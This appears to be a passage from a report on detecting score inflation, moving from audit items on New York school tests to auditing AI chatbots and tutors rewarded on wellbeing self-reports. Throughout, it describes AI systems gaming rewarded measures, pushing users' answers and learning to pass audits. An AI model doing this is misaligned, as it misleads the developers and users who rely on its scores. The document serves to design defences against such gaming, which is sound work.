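Koretz and colleagues ran the first three trials on New York's mathematics tests in grades 4, 7 and 8, where they already knew that scores were inflated. In one pilot, they added six audit items to a separate field test taken by small random samples of pupils. In another, they added up to four items per pupil to the official test. The third used questions the state had added on parts of its curriculum it had never tested before.

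None of the pilots had a baseline, so the researchers measured the gap between each pupil's results on ordinary and audit items. They then checked whether the gap was larger for "bubble students", whom teachers have most reason to coach. They defined these as pupils who had scored up to three points below the pass mark the year before.

In fourth grade, the gap was significantly larger for bubble students on all seven forms that met a minimum standard of reliability. In the pilot with the most statistical power, it was also larger for poor pupils, but the difference was only about a third as big. Results in the other grades were less convincing, and several trials found no such difference. On most seventh-grade forms, the audit items were barely harder than the ordinary ones, which suggests they were too familiar.

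Several features of the pilots made inflation hard to detect. The gap is a difference between two scores, and such differences are noisy. If both scores have the same variance, the reliability of the gap is

(average reliability of the two scores − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

Suppose the ordinary items have a reliability of .90, the few audit items have a reliability of .40, and the two scores correlate at .58. The gap between the scores then has a reliability of only about .17. It was often lower in the pilots, where only five of the eight fourth-grade forms reached .10.

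The researchers also kept many of the audit items as close as possible to the ordinary questions, so that other differences wouldn't confuse the results, but this means coaching may have helped with those items too. In two pilots every audit item was multiple-choice, so pupils could still answer by eliminating wrong options. In one grade the state seems to have made the ordinary questions less predictable at the same time, which left little difference between them and the audit items.

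These problems would mostly hide inflation, so the fourth-grade result is fairly good evidence that audit items can detect it. The null results are harder to interpret. The method also assumes that, without coaching, bubble students would do at least as well on the audit items as other students with the same results on the ordinary items. That is plausible when the audit items differ slightly in style, but less certain when they cover whole topics the state had never tested.

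*Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick, 2010), a comment on the proposal, lists cheating and adaptive testing among its subjects. Both are difficult cases for audit items. A teacher who corrects pupils' answer sheets can raise scores on both the ordinary and audit items, leaving no gap between them. On an adaptive test, pupils answer different questions, so researchers can compare the two kinds of item only through estimates of difficulty, which coaching may have distorted.

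Koretz and Béguin think the alternative of making the whole test unpredictable is impractical, because it would require too many new questions and make scores hard to compare between years.

### A push that leaves no gap

A general response push makes audit items ineffective, just as corrected answer sheets do. In the earlier ten-item example, a developer could add audit items that are also self-reports and leave them out of the reward. The table shows the average rise per item from one unit of effort. Its last column shows an ideal outside measure, on the same scale, that follows the construct and doesn't respond to mood or a wish to please.

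| One unit of effort spent on | Ordinary items | Self-report audit items | Outside measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real improvement | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Coaching | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| General response push | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |

Coaching produces a gap of 0.20 between the ordinary and audit items. The push produces no gap, so it looks like real improvement on the audit items. Adding more audit items or running the usual invariance tests wouldn't help if the push affects each answer the way real improvement would. The audit has to use a different method, take place at a different time or rely on another person's judgment.

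### Later answers, other people and behavior

The easiest change is to ask again later, when a brief lift in mood should have faded. In the British advice trial, the immediate advantage of talking about hobbies had almost disappeared by the follow-up. But delay doesn't remove response shift. It also slows development, and some respondents drop out.

For learning, the delay can be much longer. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011) describes the wider project behind the New York pilots. That project was also meant to check whether trends in school scores carried over to high school and college performance. The grant was about $1.56 million over five years. Few developers would wait that long to evaluate each version of a tutor, though they could use such results to choose a better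 short-term test.

Friends and relatives can report on a user's wellbeing without having talked to the chatbot. In 2009 the psychologists Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of .42 between people's ratings of their own wellbeing and ratings by people who knew them. This is high enough to make friends' ratings useful, but a study that relies on them needs a larger sample. If changes in the two ratings are correlated to the same degree, a real gain of 0.2 standard deviations in users' own ratings would appear as a gain of about 0.08 in their friends' ratings. Detecting the gain would take about 2,200 friends in each group, compared with 390 users rating themselves.

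A friend may also repeat what the user has told them, so a chatbot that persuades a user that they are flourishing can influence both the user's rating and the friend's. The user and the friend both need to consent. The loneliest users of a companion chatbot may have no one who can rate them, although they are the people whose wellbeing the developer most needs to check.

For depression, the best-established check is an interview by a clinician who doesn't know which version of the system the patient used. The result still depends partly on what the patient says.

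A passing mood affects behavior less than it affects questionnaire answers, but the value of a behavioral measure depends on how closely it reflects what the developer wants to improve. A sleep recording is a good check on an app for insomnia, but the number of messages someone sends is a poor check on loneliness, because a lonely person may send more or fewer. In the experiments on flattering chatbots, participants' messages to the other person in the dispute were a better check than their ratings of the chatbot. Developers should decide in advance which behavior would count as an improvement, and choose behavior outside the product where they can. Collecting data on that behavior may intrude on users' privacy more than a questionnaire would.

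For AI tutors, testing pupils without AI is the check with the strongest evidence. In the GPT-4 trial, an exam taken without AI revealed harm that practice grades did not show. Such an exam needs new problems, because a tutor can coach pupils for familiar ones. It takes up pupils' time, and it can't measure wellbeing.

### Keeping some users on the old version

All these checks are more useful with a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group that doesn't get the optimized system. Both groups answer the same questions on the same dates, so regression to the mean and repeated asking should affect them equally. If the holdout keeps an old version through many launches, the comparison can also reveal slow changes too small to notice in any one A/B test.

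If the system generally pushes people's responses toward better scores, comparing their self-reports with those of a randomly assigned holdout group counts that push as part of the benefit. The comparison therefore also needs an outside measure.

The holdout must also be large. To detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a developer needs about 3,100 answers from the holdout group, even if the other group is enormous. If 40% of people respond, the developer must keep about 7,800 users on the old version. Those users miss out if the update is helpful, and some will use another company's chatbot in the meantime.

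Mitchell and colleagues point out that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations, and that willing participants are not typical users. A developer can reduce both problems by assigning users different versions of the system during normal use, if they have agreed to take part.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A recent social media experiment shows how to keep these measures apart. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of ranking posts that were meant to reduce political hostility or inform people better. They randomly assigned 2,729 of the 9,386 participants to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. For the rest, a browser extension changed what they saw on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US presidential election. The control group's posts also went through the research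 server, with the same half-second delay, so a slower feed couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables* describes a plan to survey people both in and outside their feeds. Brief questions would appear among the posts at most once a week, while longer surveys outside the feed would measure the outcomes, including wellbeing on the WHO-5. Only half of each group would get the in-feed questions, so the researchers could check whether being asked them changed people's other answers. A company could similarly train on the in-feed answers and keep the outside surveys for the audit.

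People completed outcome surveys before the election and again before the inauguration, and the results were mixed. Across the five rankings, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. A broader index of hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, but people's reported experiences on the platforms became slightly worse, by 0.038. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing. Time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell on Facebook and Reddit.

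One ranking added posts from reliable news organizations. It reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, one of the two best results, but it also had the worst effect on people's experiences, at −0.068. Anyone who had measured only hostility would have missed the second effect. The ranking also didn't significantly improve knowledge of the news, although that was its original purpose.

Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, about 40% of the sample. With that survey alone, groups of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.1 standard deviations or more. The earlier surveys made the comparison more precise, but the study could still have missed a small effect on wellbeing. None of the rankings were trained on users' survey answers, and the outcomes were mostly self-reports. The experiment therefore shows that developers can run such a design at scale, but it doesn't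 test whether they could use it to catch a system trained to raise survey scores.

### Stopping, lower weights and thresholds

A developer can also use an audit to decide when to stop training. Suppose a team pauses training four times and measures the gains since training began. The rewarded score has risen by 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 standard deviations, and the audit measure by 0.06, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.09. The early gap is only a weak warning, because two imperfect measures rarely rise by the same amount. The audit measure later stops rising while the rewarded score continues to climb, which is a stronger warning, and the team should return to an earlier version.

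The reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues support such a rule, because stopping near the peak of the large model's score would have helped. But the researchers could use that model to score as many replies as they wanted. With real people, reliably distinguishing a rise of 0.12 from one of 0.09 would take about 17,400 answers for each version. Most developers would therefore notice only a large divergence, and it might appear weeks after the training that caused it.

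A developer can also give a manipulable score less weight. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik have shown why someone who makes decisions from such data should commit to using it less than its apparent accuracy would justify. In a simplified version of their argument, a health service pays app makers according to a wellbeing score multiplied by a weight b, and wants the payment to match each app's real benefit. The more the score counts, the more the makers inflate it, and some are better at this than others:

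score = real benefit + b × skill at inflating

If benefit and skill are unrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the average squared error of the payments is

(1 − b)² + b⁴

With full weight, b = 1, the error is 1, which is no better than ignoring the score. If the service keeps re-estimating the weight from the inflated scores, the weight settles at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is lower because reducing it also gives the makers less reason to inflate. That weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

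In AI training, reducing the weight on a measure helps only if the system also has other rewards, or a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. If the measure is the only reward, halving its weight doesn't change which behavior scores highest. Frankel and Kartik prove their result for people responding to incentives, and nobody has tested it on a chatbot trained with a wellbeing scale.

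Thresholds also limit the pressure, by giving no extra reward above a level that is good enough. The fixed boost for videos in *Retentive Relevance* already works like this. A threshold for each user can recreate the problem of bubble students, because the system gets the most reward by raising people who are just below it. A threshold for the average avoids this but can hide harm to a few people.

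In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a related rule called *quantilization*, in which a system picks at random from the top fraction q of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. This makes a harmful option at most 1/q times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick from all the options. If one chatbot version in 1,000 is dangerous, picking from the top tenth raises the chance of choosing it to at most 1%. The rule also lowers performance somewhat. In the earlier example with 100 versions and a correlation of 0.6, the expected true standing falls from 1.5 to about 1.0 standard deviations above average. The 1/q limit is mathematically proven, but it helps only if harmful versions were rare to begin with.

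Developers can also combine measures with different weaknesses. In the ten-item example, averaging the ordinary items with the ideal outside measure gives 0.10 for real improvement, 0.10 for coaching and 0.075 for the push. Real improvement now beats the push but only ties with coaching. Rewarding the lower of the two scores instead gives 0.10, 0 and 0, so only real improvement is rewarded. This also works if the outside measure picks up only half of a real improvement, though random error would then matter more. The reward gates on AI tutors work similarly, since a high gain can't make up for a failed check.

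The measures need to have different sources of error. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that combining several reward models reduced but didn't eliminate the exploitation of their errors, because the models had some errors in common. Two wellbeing questionnaires have this problem if the same good mood raises scores on both. Once a measure becomes part of the reward, the developer can no longer use it to audit the system and needs another one.

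### How an audit wears out

An audit measure can become a target even if training never uses it. Suppose a company launches only chatbot versions that pass its audit, and a bad version passes by luck 10% of the time. If the team submits 20 versions of a bad design, revising it each time, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. This process selects for passing the audit, and the team will also learn which changes help a version pass.

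Reusing the same audit items every year causes similar trouble in schools, where teachers come to recognize them. Koretz and Béguin suggest giving the items to only a sample of pupils at first, or rotating different sets.

A closing gap is therefore hard to interpret. The system may have stopped exploiting the rewarded measure, or it may have learned to raise the audit measure too. In New York, there may also have been no gap because the state had improved the ordinary test. A new audit of a different kind can help distinguish these possibilities, so it is worth keeping one in reserve.

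It also matters who runs the audit. Audit items can make a school system's gains look smaller but never larger, so people in a system judged by those gains have little reason to want them. Koretz and Béguin conclude that self-monitoring assessments need either a change in policy or a third party with no stake in the scores. An AI company has the same conflict of interest when a launch depends on the result.

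### A protocol for developers

1. Write down the construct, the changes that would count as harm, and who might be harmed. Koretz and Béguin treat defining the construct as essential, but nobody has tested whether this step by itself reduces score inflation.
2. Choose one measure to reward, at least two to audit it and one to keep in reserve. At least one audit measure should not rely on users' descriptions of themselves. Separate tests have exposed inflation in schools, and exams without AI have exposed it in tutoring. Outside checks on chatbots trained with full wellbeing scales are untested.
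3. Before optimization starts, record the rewarded and audit measures for the same users. The New York pilots show how much harder detection is without a baseline.
4. Randomly keep some users on the old version, and question everyone on the same schedule. Researchers have tested this design with social media feeds, though not with a system rewarded for wellbeing scores.
5. Optimize in short stages, with a limited weight or a threshold, and stop when the audit measure stops improving. Evidence for stopping comes from experiments with reward models, and the case for lower weights and thresholds is mostly theoretical.
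6. Confirm the chosen version with new users, including a follow-up some weeks later and separate results for the people most at risk. Trials have tested delayed follow-up, but not as a rule for deciding which chatbot to launch.
7. Record every version that goes through the audit, including those that fail, and ask an outside group to run the reserve measure. If the company uses its result to revise the system, the outside group should choose a new one for the next round. Nobody has tested how many rounds an audit of a chatbot can survive.
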